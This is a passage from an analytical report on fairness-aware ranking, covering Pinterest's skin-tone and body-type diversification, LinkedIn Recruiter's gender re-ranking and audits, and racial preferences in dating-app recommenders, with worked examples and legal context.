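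Seyal wanted Pinterest to mix the best pictures from each range of skin tones into everyone's results. Seyal rejected the alternative of guessing each user's skin tone and showing matching pictures, partly because classifying users by race might be illegal and partly because it would have made the service worse. A hairdresser, for example, has clients of every skin tone.

This varied default resembles the balanced design for image search. Sandler (2023) pointed out in *Pinterest's new body technology aims to increase plus-size representation* that it applies whether or not the user has asked for it. Pinterest also kept the filter, so people can still limit a beauty search to a single range of skin tones.

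### Which requests and which pictures

*Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) describes how Pinterest built the varied default. The system first checks whether a request should trigger it, since skin tone matters in a search for lipstick but not in one for kitchen tiles. It applies the default to beauty and fashion searches, fashion and wedding items on the related products page, and fashion and beauty Pins in a new user's first home feed. The team chose these cases based on user feedback, research and the skin tone words people were adding to their searches.

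The home feed is not on the list. Silva and colleagues reason that people expect their home feed to follow the interests they have shown, whereas someone looking at dresses may want styles and fabrics that suit their taste, shown on a variety of models. Personalisation then applies to the clothes and representation to the models. This is a sensible compromise, though it leaves the home feed, the most personal part of the service, unchanged.

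The system also has to identify the skin tones in each picture. *Powering Inclusive Search & Recommendations with Our New Visual Skin Tone Model* (Fawaz, Juneja and Xue, 2020) explains how Pinterest's software sorts pictures into the four ranges. The first version built in-house found the face, removed the eyes and lips, took the dominant colour of the remaining skin, converted it to a number on a light-to-dark scale and compared that with thresholds. If it found no face, it searched for skin-coloured pixels. The next version replaced these steps with a neural network, which works better with hands, sunglasses and odd lighting.

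If a face detector misses dark-skinned faces more often than light ones, the missed pictures get no label and the ranking cannot promote them. Fawaz and colleagues report that their first in-house version correctly identified about ten times as many of the darker-skinned pictures in their test set as the system it replaced. Even if the new version identified all of them, the older system identified only about a tenth.

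### Finding varied candidates

Re-ranking needs varied candidates, so Pinterest also changed how it retrieves them. The simplest method fetches more candidates than usual, up to twice as many in the feed for new users, and then cuts the pool back to its normal size by taking pictures from each skin tone range in turn. Fetching extra candidates slows the system down, which limits how many it can fetch.

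For searches by visual similarity, many computers each search part of the collection and send back their closest matches. The system normally merges these lists and keeps only the closest matches overall. In the method that Silva and colleagues call bucketised retrieval, it also keeps a separate short list for each skin tone range, so that good matches with darker skin aren't discarded. For typed searches, engineers can set a minimum share, requiring, say, that a fifth of the candidates for "dress" come from the darker ranges. The system scans the collection as usual until it risks missing the minimum, then accepts only pictures that help to meet it.

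In an experiment on related products, bucketised retrieval increased the diversity of the candidates by 8 per cent on the company's measure, but that of the final list by only about 1 per cent. Silva and colleagues took this as a sign that the ranking stage needed more tuning. Retrieval can only find pictures that people have uploaded, and Pinterest has tried to increase the supply with a fund that pays and trains creators from under-represented groups.

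### Putting them in order

Round-robin, Pinterest's first re-ranking method, splits the scored candidates into one list per skin tone range, leaves out those below a minimum score, and takes the best remaining picture from each list in turn. It can skip a range whose list runs out. The method is fast and easy to understand, but it doesn't account for how much the candidates above the minimum score differ in relevance, so an adequate match from a scarce range can displace an excellent one from another range.

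From 2021 Pinterest replaced round-robin with a determinantal point process, a model that comes from the physics of particles that avoid one another. It gives each possible set of pictures a total:

total = 2θ × (sum of the relevance scores) + log det(S)

S is a table of how similar each pair of pictures is, in this case by skin tone. Its determinant, det(S), is close to 1 if the pictures are all unlike each other and close to 0 if any two are nearly the same. A larger θ gives relevance more weight. Checking every possible set would take too long, so the system builds the list one picture at a time, always adding the one that gives the highest total. According to the survey *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026), this shortcut reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible total, provided that adding an item never lowers the total.

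The earlier re-ranking example had three candidates from group A, scoring 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and two from group B, scoring 0.75 and 0.70. Suppose pictures from the same group have a similarity of 0.8 and pictures from different groups 0.2. For a pair, det(S) is 1 minus the square of the similarity, which gives 0.36 for two A pictures and 0.96 for a mixed pair. The picture scoring 0.90 goes first. With θ at 4, and leaving out the first picture's score because it is common to both options, the choice for second place is:

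A (0.85): 8 × 0.85 + log 0.36 = 5.78

B (0.75): 8 × 0.75 + log 0.96 = 5.96

The B picture comes second and the A picture third. With θ at 5, the A picture narrowly moves into second place and the B picture comes third. When θ is above about 12, all three places go to group A. The scarcer group's advantage shrinks gradually here, whereas the fixed bonus in the earlier example disappeared once a group had one item in the list. Unlike a ranking with minimum counts, this method doesn't guarantee a group any particular number of places.

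Pinterest tested the new method against round-robin on related products in spring 2022. Diversity fell slightly, but clicks and saves rose by more than 5 per cent, and the proportion of users who bought something rose by 1.3 per cent. When round-robin replaced the old ranking there in 2020, the company had found no effect on engagement. So round-robin produced less engagement than a more flexible mix could have, which the comparison with the old ranking could not reveal.

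### Counting pages with Div@k

Pinterest's main measure of diversity, Div@k, is the share of queries for which every group appears at least once in the top k results:

Div@k = (1 / number of queries) × Σ over queries of Π over groups of I(group appears in the top k)

I is 1 if the group appears and 0 if it doesn't. The product of these values for one query is 1 only if every group appears. Pictures without visible skin do not count towards k. The table applies the formula to four invented queries with k = 10.

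| Query | Lightest | Second lightest | Second darkest | Darkest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer dresses | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Denim jackets | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Wedding guest outfits | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridal hair | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Results for two of the four queries show every skin tone range, so Div@10 is 0.5. The dresses count as much as the evenly mixed jackets, although seven of the dress models are in the lightest range. The wedding outfits count as little as the bridal hair, which shows only the lightest range. Div@k therefore measures representation as coverage, not whether the ranges have equal shares or match any population. It also depends on k. For related products, Silva and colleagues found that Div@6 was about 45 per cent lower than Div@10, and Div@15 about 28 per cent higher.

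As a secondary measure, the team tracked how evenly the results were split between the four skin tone ranges. An even split is a convenient target because it needs no data about users, but as with any system of equal shares, the outcome depends on where the lines between groups are drawn.

### The 2023 experiment

*Designing Inclusive Platforms* reports a field experiment on the Related Pins page. The experiment covered 638,683 users in the United States, Canada, Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand, and ran from late March to late April 2023. When users clicked on a fashion picture, half got the existing suggestions and the other half got suggestions that a determinantal point process had re-ranked to diversify skin tones.

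The share of queries with all four ranges in the top 20 roughly tripled. Pictures in the two darker ranges got about 33 per cent more impressions (times shown). Users saved about 15 per cent more of them, and over 25 per cent more in some categories, such as dresses. Total saves rose by 0.5 per cent, too little to distinguish from zero. Even on the new pages, pictures of lighter-skinned people got more than 70 per cent of the impressions.

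The effect differed between users. The researchers identified people who had been in the top fifth over the previous three months both for the variety of skin tones they saw and for how often they saved pictures of darker-skinned people. These users saved about 11 per cent more in total under the new ranking. The researchers treat this as unmet demand, which is plausible, but it is odd to look for unmet demand among people who already saw the most variety. The selection criteria would have excluded anyone who wanted darker-skinned models but rarely found them.

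### Whether representation cost anything

The paper concludes that representation need not reduce engagement. Its estimate for total saves has a standard error of 0.0197, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.3 per cent to a rise of 4.4 per cent. The experiment gives no sign of a 3 per cent loss, which would matter to a large company, but it was too imprecise to rule one out.

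A second experiment in the same paper, with about 838,000 users, provides better evidence. All of them already saw results with a range of skin tones, and half also saw a wider range of body types. Impressions of larger bodies tripled. Total saves rose by 0.1 per cent, and the confidence interval runs only from a fall of 1.4 per cent to a rise of 1.6 per cent. This is reasonable evidence that adding body types reduced saves little or not at all. It also makes a large loss from skin tone variety less likely, although the experiment didn't test that.

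Some people may still have lost a little. If one group's saves rose by 11 per cent and the total hardly moved, everyone else's probably fell slightly. The estimate for them is negative, but not statistically significant. If the first group had made a fifth of all saves, for example, a total rise of 0.5 per cent would imply a fall of about 2 per cent among the rest. The creators and shops behind pictures with lighter skin tones certainly lost exposure. People who had mostly engaged with such pictures saw 14 of them in a page of 20, down from 16. The paper does not report how this affected anyone's sales or visits.

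The paper's most striking figure is a 70 per cent rise in the odds that a user saved pictures from all four skin-tone ranges. A change in odds can exaggerate the change in the share of users, but only slightly when the behaviour is rare. The paper keeps the shares confidential, but working back from its standard error gives estimates of about 0.75 per cent of users with the old ranking and 1.3 per cent with the new one, a gain of around half a percentage point. The paper's discussion section gives the rise as 53 per cent and does not explain the difference.

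*Inclusive Platform Design* (Kumar, Silva and Singh, 2025) was also not independent of Pinterest, because Silva and Singh had helped to build the company's system. The three researchers registered the experiment two years after it ended, so the public has no earlier plan to compare with the analysis. The experiment's size and random assignment still make it much stronger evidence than a company's usual claims about its own product.

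Silva and colleagues explain that if the old ranking was inefficient, a better one could improve both diversity and engagement. A system that treats a model's skin as part of a dress's style does sound inefficient. But once a company has removed the inefficiency, any further gain in diversity has to reduce engagement. The experiments suggest that Pinterest's first steps reduced engagement little, if at all, but they don't show that the same would be true of an equal split.

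### Greater visibility or real preference

People tend to save more of whatever they see more of, so greater visibility alone might explain the 15 per cent rise. The researchers reply that saving a picture takes a deliberate decision, unlike a stray click. They argue that if users had not wanted the added pictures, total saves should have fallen and users should have hidden more pictures, but they detected neither change. Saves of darker-skinned pictures also rose when the researchers compared the same position on the page in both groups, so better placement cannot fully explain the rise. In an analysis of individual queries, users also saved a larger share of the darker-skinned pictures they saw.

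That last finding is hard to reconcile with the headline figures. If impressions rose by 33 per cent and saves by 15 per cent, pictures of people with darker skin were saved less often per impression than before, and the extra impressions led to saves at about half the original rate. Both results can be right if the query analysis gives more weight to people who save little. But the totals suggest that much of the increase in saves came from greater visibility. The body type experiment had a similar result, with three times the impressions and about two-thirds more saves.

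There is fairly good evidence that people accepted the new pictures about as readily as the ones they replaced. That acceptance is enough to support the varied default, even if people had no hidden preference for it.

Pinterest introduced the ranking for everyone in May 2023. Nine months later, the researchers drew a new random sample of about 800,000 users. Total saves were stable, and people were still saving a more varied set of pictures than before the launch, though less so than during the experiment. There was no longer a control group, so other changes to the service or its users could have contributed. The results make it unlikely that the effect was only novelty, but people would probably keep saving more varied pictures for as long as they were shown them.

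### Sorting bodies by machine

In September 2023 Pinterest (2023) announced software that sorts the people in pictures by body shape and size, and said it had applied it to over 3.5 billion images. Staff first reviewed thousands of pictures by hand, according to Axios' *Pinterest taps AI to give bigger bodies more visibility* (2023), and the software can make a prediction even if only part of a body is visible. The company claimed a fivefold improvement in the representation of body types in American searches for women's fashion.

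Silva and colleagues devote one paragraph of their paper to ethics. They write that skin tone is a property of the picture, that the system does not try to predict a user's ethnicity, and that the labels do not help to train the ranking models. These are real protections for users, but they leave out the people in the pictures, who may never have heard of Pinterest, since users can save images from anywhere on the web. A record of a user's tastes can also hint at their identity. For example, an advertiser could guess at somebody's race from how often they save pictures of dark-skinned models.

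For body types, Pinterest consulted the National Association to Advance Fat Acceptance, the model Tess Holliday and several plus-size creators. Holliday welcomed a service where people can find what they want without adding words about size. It is better to consult people affected by a classification than not to, but a few advisers cannot consent for everyone in billions of pictures. For image search, Google has proposed a standard format that creators and shops can use to label the skin tone and hair in their own pictures. This would give them more say, but it would miss unlabelled pictures, and the person who uploads a photograph is often not the person in it.

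It is also debatable whether more classification is the right answer to complaints about a classifier. Bhattacharjee and Ribes (2025), in *Technical Responses To Critique*, study how engineers designed new cameras in response to criticism that existing ones handled dark skin badly. Pinterest's response was similarly technical. In Pinterest's defence, a service can't check whether it is leaving out some skin tones unless it can identify the ones it shows, and the old ranking already sorted by skin tone, though nobody had decided that it should.

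### The policy in 2026

Pinterest still appears to use the varied default. Its page *Inclusion and representation*, online in June 2026, describes the default in the present tense for skin tones and body types, and reports that over 5 billion images have body type labels. The filters also remain, and Pinterest (2024) added one for body type. It reported 66 per cent higher engagement among people who used that filter, but they chose to use it and may already have been more engaged. In July 2026, MediaPost's *Pinterest Creator Fund Incentivizes Use Of 'Inclusive' Search Features* (2026) reported that the fund for creators had returned. Pinterest does not publish the current value of θ or the current mix of skin tones, so it could weaken the policy considerably without changing its description.

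## Candidate lists in LinkedIn Recruiter

LinkedIn Recruiter is a search tool that LinkedIn sells to employers. A recruiter enters job titles, skills and a location, and the tool ranks the members who match. Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, cite company figures of 5.7 million users at 1.1 million companies.

The relevance score combines estimates of how well qualified a member is and how likely they are to answer a recruiter's message. LinkedIn also personalises later rankings based on which profiles a recruiter opens and which members they contact. In 2018 it began re-ranking the list so that its mix of men and women matched that of everyone who fitted the search.

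### Why a recruiter's taste carries less weight

A shopper who skips a yellow dress treats nobody unfairly, so Pinterest could reasonably count a fall in saves as a drawback. LinkedIn Recruiter ranks people who need work, and they may never learn that they were passed over in a search. The recruiter is also choosing for an employer, who has a legitimate interest in finding someone who can do the job.

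The law also bars employers from acting on some preferences that people may act on when choosing a partner. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022) explain in *Fairness in Information Access Systems* that job applicants in the United States can challenge a hiring practice for disparate impact, meaning that it disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, without showing that anyone meant to discriminate. If applicants show the disproportion, the employer can still try to justify the practice.

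A recommender can favour men even when gender is removed from its data. According to MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn's job-matching AI was biased. The company's solution?* (2021), LinkedIn's algorithms ignored names, ages, genders and races, but they learned from behaviour that differs between men and women. Men listed more skills that they were less good at, and often engaged more aggressively with recruiters. A system that ranks candidates higher if they are likely to reply will tend to favour men who are no better qualified. The rival site ZipRecruiter told the magazine that it ignores names and similar details and classifies people by 64 other kinds of information. LinkedIn's experience suggests that ignoring such details may not be enough to prevent bias.

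### Minimum and maximum counts

Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe the re-ranking method that LinkedIn chose, which they call DetGreedy. It needs a desired share, p, for each group. At every position k in the list, it tries to satisfy:

⌊p × k⌋ ≤ number of people from the group in the top k ≤ ⌈p × k⌉

The brackets on the left round down to a whole number and those on the right round up. The system sorts the candidates in each group by relevance score and then fills the list from the top. If a group is about to fall below its minimum at any position, its best remaining candidate gets the place. Otherwise, the place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from the groups that have not reached their maximum. The limits apply at every position because recruiters pay most attention to the top of a list.

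Suppose 40 per cent of the people who match a search are women. The best eight men score 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.87 and 0.85, and the best four women score 0.89, 0.86, 0.82 and 0.80. Ranking by score alone would put two women in the top ten, in sixth and ninth place. DetGreedy works as follows.

| Position | Minimum women so far | Maximum women so far | Best remaining man | Best remaining woman | Choice |
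|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | Man |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.89 | Man |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.89 | Woman |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.86 | Man |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.86 | Woman |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.82 | Man |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.82 | Man |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.82 | Woman |
| 9 | 3 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.80 | Man |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.80 | Woman |

The total score falls by about 1 per cent, from 8.97 to 8.87, and two men lose their places. Every woman appears at the last position the rule allows, so the women's average position is 6.5 and the men's is 4.8. The list meets the rule's standard for representation, but the women on it still get less exposure than the men.

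The maximum works against women when they score higher. If eight of the ten best candidates were women, the rule would reduce their number to four.

Geyik and colleagues proved that DetGreedy can always meet its minimums with up to three groups if each has enough candidates. With four or more, it can miss a minimum because two groups may need the same position. They also designed a slower method that looks several positions ahead and always meets the minimums, but DetGreedy kept more of the original relevance in simulations. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) documents a version of the method in AIF360, a free software toolkit that other companies can also use.

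### Measuring skew

To measure how far a list departs from the desired shares, Geyik and colleagues use skew:

skew of a group at k = ln (group's share of the top k ÷ group's desired share)

Zero means the two shares match, and a negative number means the group is underrepresented. In the example, ranking by score alone gives women a skew of ln (0.2 ÷ 0.4), or −0.69, and men a skew of ln (0.8 ÷ 0.6), or 0.29. After re-ranking, both are zero. (A worked example in the paper mistakenly gives ln 0.5 as −0.3.) MinSkew is the lowest skew of any group, so it measures how badly the worst-off group does but doesn't identify that group.

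Skew is easy to explain, and *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) suggests it for the ranked lists that recruitment agencies use. But near the top of a list, it changes sharply from one place to the next. With one woman in the first three places, the skew in the example is −0.18, and no whole number of women would make it zero.

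### The matching pool as the benchmark

LinkedIn takes its reference distribution from the people who match the search. If women are 40 per cent of the matches for sales associates in Anchorage, they should be about 40 per cent of the top results. Geyik and colleagues link this to equal opportunity, the principle that qualified people should have the same chance of a good outcome whatever their group. Using the gender mix of all LinkedIn members instead would give every search the same target, whatever the job.

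The company also had a practical reason. Recruiter's *LinkedIn launches gender diversity insights in products* (2018) reported that LinkedIn was adding gender figures to its talent pool reports at the same time. A recruiter could read that a pool was 40 per cent women and then see roughly that share in the results.

This benchmark is easier to defend than equal shares because it doesn't require an employer to consider people who lack the skills. Its weakness is that "qualified" means "matches the search terms". Suppose 500 women and 500 men could do a job, but a third of the women have not listed the skill the recruiter typed. The matching pool is then 40 per cent women, and a top ten with four women gets a perfect score for representation even though half of the capable people are women. If only a tenth of the matches are women, the rule doesn't require a woman above tenth place. An unnecessary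 requirement that excludes many women also lowers the target for women, because the target is based on whoever matches the search.

*Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023) distinguishes between an algorithm treating members equally and the wider aim of an equitable product. Behzad and colleagues describe one measure that LinkedIn places under the wider aim. A prompt alerts recruiters when a group is underrepresented in their results and suggests changes to the filters. Changing the filters could widen a skewed pool, which re-ranking cannot do. The auditors never saw the prompt in their searches.

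### The 2018 field experiment

LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users. A random half got the re-ranked lists, and the other half got lists ranked by a score that the company had tuned to predict successful hires.

| Measure | Score alone | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
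| Messages sent by recruiters | baseline | within 1%, not significant |
| Messages with a positive reply | baseline | within 1%, not significant |

The share of searches with representative results nearly tripled. The worse-off gender rose from about 77 per cent of its expected share to about 99 per cent. LinkedIn then introduced the method for all Recruiter users worldwide.

The starting figure of 33 per cent sounds worse than it is, because a search counts as representative only if no group falls below its minimum at any position. In a large pool that is 40 per cent women, even a random order would start with two women or three men, and so fail by the third position, 38 per cent of the time. The skew figures are better evidence that the old ranking favoured one gender.

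The result for messages is reassuring about possible downsides, and more precise than Pinterest's estimate for saves. But it covers all the candidates on the lists together, and Geyik and colleagues did not report whether recruiters wrote to more women or whether employers hired more of them. All three researchers worked for LinkedIn, and the company published only relative figures for its business measures.

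### An outside audit

Behzad and colleagues checked the results without LinkedIn's permission or knowledge. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran 78 searches from New York and collected about 26,000 ranked candidates, inferring gender mainly from first names. They used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version that shows only people within three steps of the searcher's network.

Women were underrepresented in the first 25 places in nearly every search based on a real job advert, and the gap mostly closed by about the 75th place. Average MinSkew was −0.36 in the top 25 and −0.21 in the top 100, well below the −0.011 that LinkedIn had reported. When the auditors repeated a search on later days, women were also about 7 percentage points more likely than men to drop out of the top 25.

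Some of this is noise, because MinSkew is the skew of whichever group is worse off, so chance variation in either direction makes it negative. When the auditors put candidates in random order, women's average skew in the top 25 was −0.11. In the real rankings it was −0.25 for general job titles and −0.14 for searches based on adverts, with wide variation between searches. The audit therefore gives moderate evidence that the top of the list favours men.

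It gives stronger evidence that the lists were not following the published rule, which would allow little random variation. LinkedIn may have changed its system since 2019. It may also apply the rule to a larger pool than Recruiter Lite shows, or label people's gender differently.

The auditors also compared general searches with national labour statistics. The gaps were much larger than those measured against the top 200 results, which suggests that the pool may be skewed too. But the searches covered only New York, so the auditors did not make strong claims about the size of the bias.

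### Wrong labels and overlapping groups

DetGreedy must group candidates before it can rank them, so LinkedIn infers their gender. In HR Brew (2022), the company said that it does not tag individuals as male or female, to avoid misgendering them. That is hard to reconcile with the published method, unless the company meant that recruiters never see a label or that the system had changed.

Gender labelling mistakes matter most when the mislabelled candidates have high scores. If the software mislabels one person in ten in a pool of 40 women and 60 men, it will label 42 people as women, six of whom are men. If men tend to score higher, those six will rise to the top of the women's list, and in the worst case men will take all four places meant for women in the top ten.

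Mehrotra and Vishnoi confirmed in simulations that wrong labels can make a supposedly fair ranking break its own limits (*Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, 2022). Their alternative uses probabilities instead of labels. Someone the software estimates is 70 per cent likely to be a woman counts as 0.7 of a woman, and the limits apply to the expected totals. The limits for the top k places must also be loosened by a factor of roughly 1 + 1/√k. If two groups should have equal shares, a limit of 50 people in the top 100 becomes about 55. They proved that no method can do much better under the same uncertainty. The guarantee depends on accurate probabilities, which a company cannot check without some reliable data.

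Behzad and colleagues report that only about 6 per cent of LinkedIn's American members have told the company their race or ethnicity. LinkedIn estimates the rest as probabilities, uses these estimates to measure fairness in aggregate and then discards them.

Another difficulty is that everyone belongs to several groups. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw pointed out in 1989 that an employer could promote Black men and white women but pass over Black women, who then struggled to prove discrimination. Similarly, a top ten of five white women, two Black men and three white men is half women and a fifth Black but includes no Black women.

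LinkedIn's method can treat each combination of attributes, such as gender and age, as a separate group. Three gender categories, including unknown, and three age bands make nine groups. DetGreedy's guarantee doesn't hold for that many groups, but the guarantee for the method that looks ahead does. Small groups still gain little, because the rule doesn't require anyone from a group that makes up 2 per cent of the pool until the 50th place.

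### Recruiters still choose

A recruiter given a representative list can still pass over every woman on it. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) describe an earlier experiment in which people chose from lists that researchers had balanced by gender. Balancing the lists reduced bias in some professions, but bias persisted in others where people had strong preferences. They also cite research on a real recruitment platform, where recruiters sent 4 to 19 per cent fewer messages to people from immigrant and minority backgrounds.

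Kaya and Bogers studied recruitment at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Their study covers 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025, for which recruiters contacted candidates about 1.35 million times. For each vacancy, a recommender suggested candidates, and recruiters could assess the suggestions or skip them and search for themselves. The study measured whether suitably qualified women and men had the same chance of selection.

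Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the recommender did. Those who looked at its suggestions and then searched for more candidates produced the fairest lists. This is some evidence that human choice does not always undo a fair ranking, but recruiters chose which vacancies to use the suggestions for, so those vacancies may have differed from the rest in other ways. Jobindex also hides names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, while LinkedIn shows names and photographs. Hiding them might do more to counter a recruiter's own bias than re-ranking can, and a company could do both.

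### The charge of unequal treatment

In the worked example, a man who scored 0.87 lost his place in the top ten to a woman who scored 0.80, and he could fairly complain that he lost it because of his gender.

The best answer is that the score is an imperfect measure of merit. It includes the chance that a candidate will reply to the recruiter, and it reflects habits of self-promotion that have little to do with ability. If qualified men and women are equally good on average, a ranking that pushes women down is probably wrong, and matching the pool's gender mix corrects the error. This answer fails if the scores are accurate and men and women differ in how well they suit a particular job. LinkedIn's published results don't show which is true for a given search.

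A company could also intervene less. FA\*IR, an earlier method, re-ranks a list only if it fails a statistical test, and *hyperFA\*IR* (2025) adapts the test to pools with a limited number of candidates. If a large pool is 40 per cent women, the top ten would include two women or fewer about 17 per cent of the time by chance, so such a list would pass a test with the usual 5 per cent threshold. A list with only one woman or none would fail and be re-ranked. Fewer men would lose places because of their gender, but more cases of moderate bias would go uncorrected. Geyik and colleagues preferred fixed shares partly because they are simpler to explain.

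Joe O'Keefe, an employment lawyer, told HR Brew that it was better to use gender only in aggregate and that predicted gender should play no part in considering a candidate for hire. Re-ranking does not fit neatly on either side of this distinction, because it is meant to achieve an aggregate gender share but does so by moving individual candidates up or down the list.

### Hiring law in the United States and Europe

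Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans sex discrimination by American employers and employment agencies, and protects men as well as women. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of a majority group don't need extra evidence to bring a claim. A 1991 amendment forbids adjusting the results of employment tests by race or sex. Courts have not settled whether a relevance score counts as such a test. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, but applicants can still bring these cases themselves.

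*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California against a company that sells hiring software, is the main test of who is liable for a ranking. Derek Mobley says the software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). In June 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

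More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday asked the court in November to break up that group and to reject wider groups based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says each customer turns on and configures the features separately. The court has set a hearing for 9 March 2027.

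States and cities have added their own rules. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. But the city's guidance exempts tools that look for people who have not applied for a job, which is what LinkedIn Recruiter mostly does.

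The European Union's AI Act classes software for recruiting and selecting people as high-risk, which makes it subject to rules on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. EU equality law already bans indirect discrimination, its equivalent of disparate impact, unless the employer can justify the practice.

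European judges have also distinguished between considering people and appointing them. In *Kalanke* (1995), the European Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men for promotion. In *Badeck* (2000), it accepted a rule that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in fields where they were underrepresented. This distinction favours LinkedIn's approach, because a place on a recruiter's list is closer to an interview than to an appointment. Neither case involved a ranking algorithm, however.

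## Racial preferences on dating apps

The case for serving individual taste is strongest on dating apps. An employer who rejects applicants because of their race is breaking the law, but nobody has to justify turning down a date. Attraction is intimate and mostly unchosen, and a company that steered people towards partners they did not want would be interfering in something far more private than the choice of a dress. Yet taste may also do the most harm here, because the people being recommended are looking for partners too. When many users share a racial preference, the people they pass over have fewer chances of finding a partner.

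### How an app can learn race from likes

A dating app can pick up a racial pattern without storing anyone's race. Many apps use collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's taste from the choices of others who have chosen similarly. In this invented example, the app records only likes, and the table adds race to help the reader.

| User | Person 1 (white) | Person 2 (white) | Person 3 (white) | Person 4 (Black) | Person 5 (Black) |
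|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Like | Like | Like | Pass | Pass |
| Beth | Like | Pass | Like | Pass | Pass |
| Carla | Like | Like | Pass | Like | Pass |
| Dina | Pass | Pass | Pass | Like | Like |
| Eve (new) | Like | Like | ? | ? | ? |

Eve has ticked "no preference" for ethnicity and has liked both people she has seen. The app weights every other user by how often they agreed with her, so Anna gets a weight of 2, Beth 1, Carla 2 and Dina 0. To score a person, it adds up the weights of the users who liked them and divides by the total weight, 5. Person 3 scores 0.6, Person 4 scores 0.4 and Person 5 scores 0.

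Persons 3 and 4 are equally popular, with two likes each, but Eve will see Person 3 first. If the app shows her one person a day and new white profiles keep arriving, she may never see Person 4. Eve has not turned down anyone Black. The pattern comes from Anna and Beth, and Eve's own choices will not correct it, because she cannot choose people she has not seen. Nader (2021) argues in *Dating Through the Filters* that collaborative filtering can worsen racial bias in this way, and that attraction may be too intimate a matter for algorithms to control.

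### When the recommended person is also a user

A match needs both people to like each other, so a dating app has to estimate two probabilities and multiply them. Suppose Eve has a 60 per cent chance of liking Person 3 and a 40 per cent chance of liking Person 4, while Person 3 has a 10 per cent chance of liking her back and Person 4 has a 50 per cent chance. The chance of a match is 0.6 × 0.1, or 6 per cent, with Person 3, and 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 per cent, with Person 4, so Person 4 ranks first.

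If most users reject Black users' profiles, Black users become less likely to match across the whole app, and a system that maximises the total number of matches will recommend them less. A good recommendation on a dating app, unlike one on a shopping site, can also use up somebody else's chance. Tomita and Yokoyama (2026), in *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, therefore treat dating app design as a problem of dividing up scarce chances to be recommended.

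### "No preference" on Coffee Meets Bagel

Coffee Meets Bagel originally sent each user one suggested partner a day. BuzzFeed News reported that an Arab woman who had chosen "no preference" for ethnicity kept getting men who appeared to be Arab or Muslim. Other users described a similar pattern, and some said they had left the app because of it. The AI Incident Database dates the problem to July 2013.

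The company confirmed that its system worked this way. The company took "no preference" to mean that a user would not mind if every suggestion came from the same group, but the woman meant that she wanted to meet all kinds of people. Arab men who asked only for Arab women could not be matched with anyone else, so the app suggested them to the few Arab women available, including those who had said they were open to anyone.

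Dawoon Kang, one of the founders, also defended the practice on grounds of revealed preference. Kang said that many people who stated no preference mostly liked people of their own ethnicity, so the app used that general pattern until it had more data on the individual.

This is a reasonable way to predict what the average user will do, but it uses other people's behaviour in place of what the user has said. Those people's likes are also weak evidence if the app had mostly shown them people of their own ethnicity. If the app had shown new users a mix of ethnicities and learned from their choices, they would have seen a few less promising suggestions, but the company would have had better data.

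### What the published figures show

Kang was right that what people say about race and what they do can differ. In 2009 OkCupid published co-founder Christian Rudder's analysis of its users' messages. Black women replied to messages more than any other group of women but got the fewest replies to their own. In his 2014 update, Rudder found that fewer users said they strongly preferred their own race, but that behaviour had hardly changed.

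Lefkowitz (2018), in *Redesign dating apps to lessen racial bias, study recommends*, reports that Black people are ten times more likely to message white people than the reverse. This figure is not good evidence of prejudice on its own, because on a site with ten white users for every Black user, the same gap would appear even if everyone chose at random. Reply rates are better evidence because they count only people who have already received a message.

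Hwang, de Paula and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Online Dating and Heterogamous Marriages*, found that in 2022 nine of the eleven American platforms they checked had a race filter, though three of the nine reserved it for paying users. They also surveyed 1,986 Black and white Americans aged roughly 31 to 51, and 23 per cent of the online daters among them had used a race filter. Black respondents were about 7 percentage points more likely than white respondents to have used one, although this estimate only just reaches the loosest conventional threshold for statistical significance.

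In thinly populated states, people with a strong preference for their own race were more likely to find a same-race partner online, but only if they used a filter. In densely populated states, filter use made no detectable difference. The survey did not ask whether people had used the filter to find a particular partner, so this only suggests that filters help people act on a preference when suitable partners are scarce.

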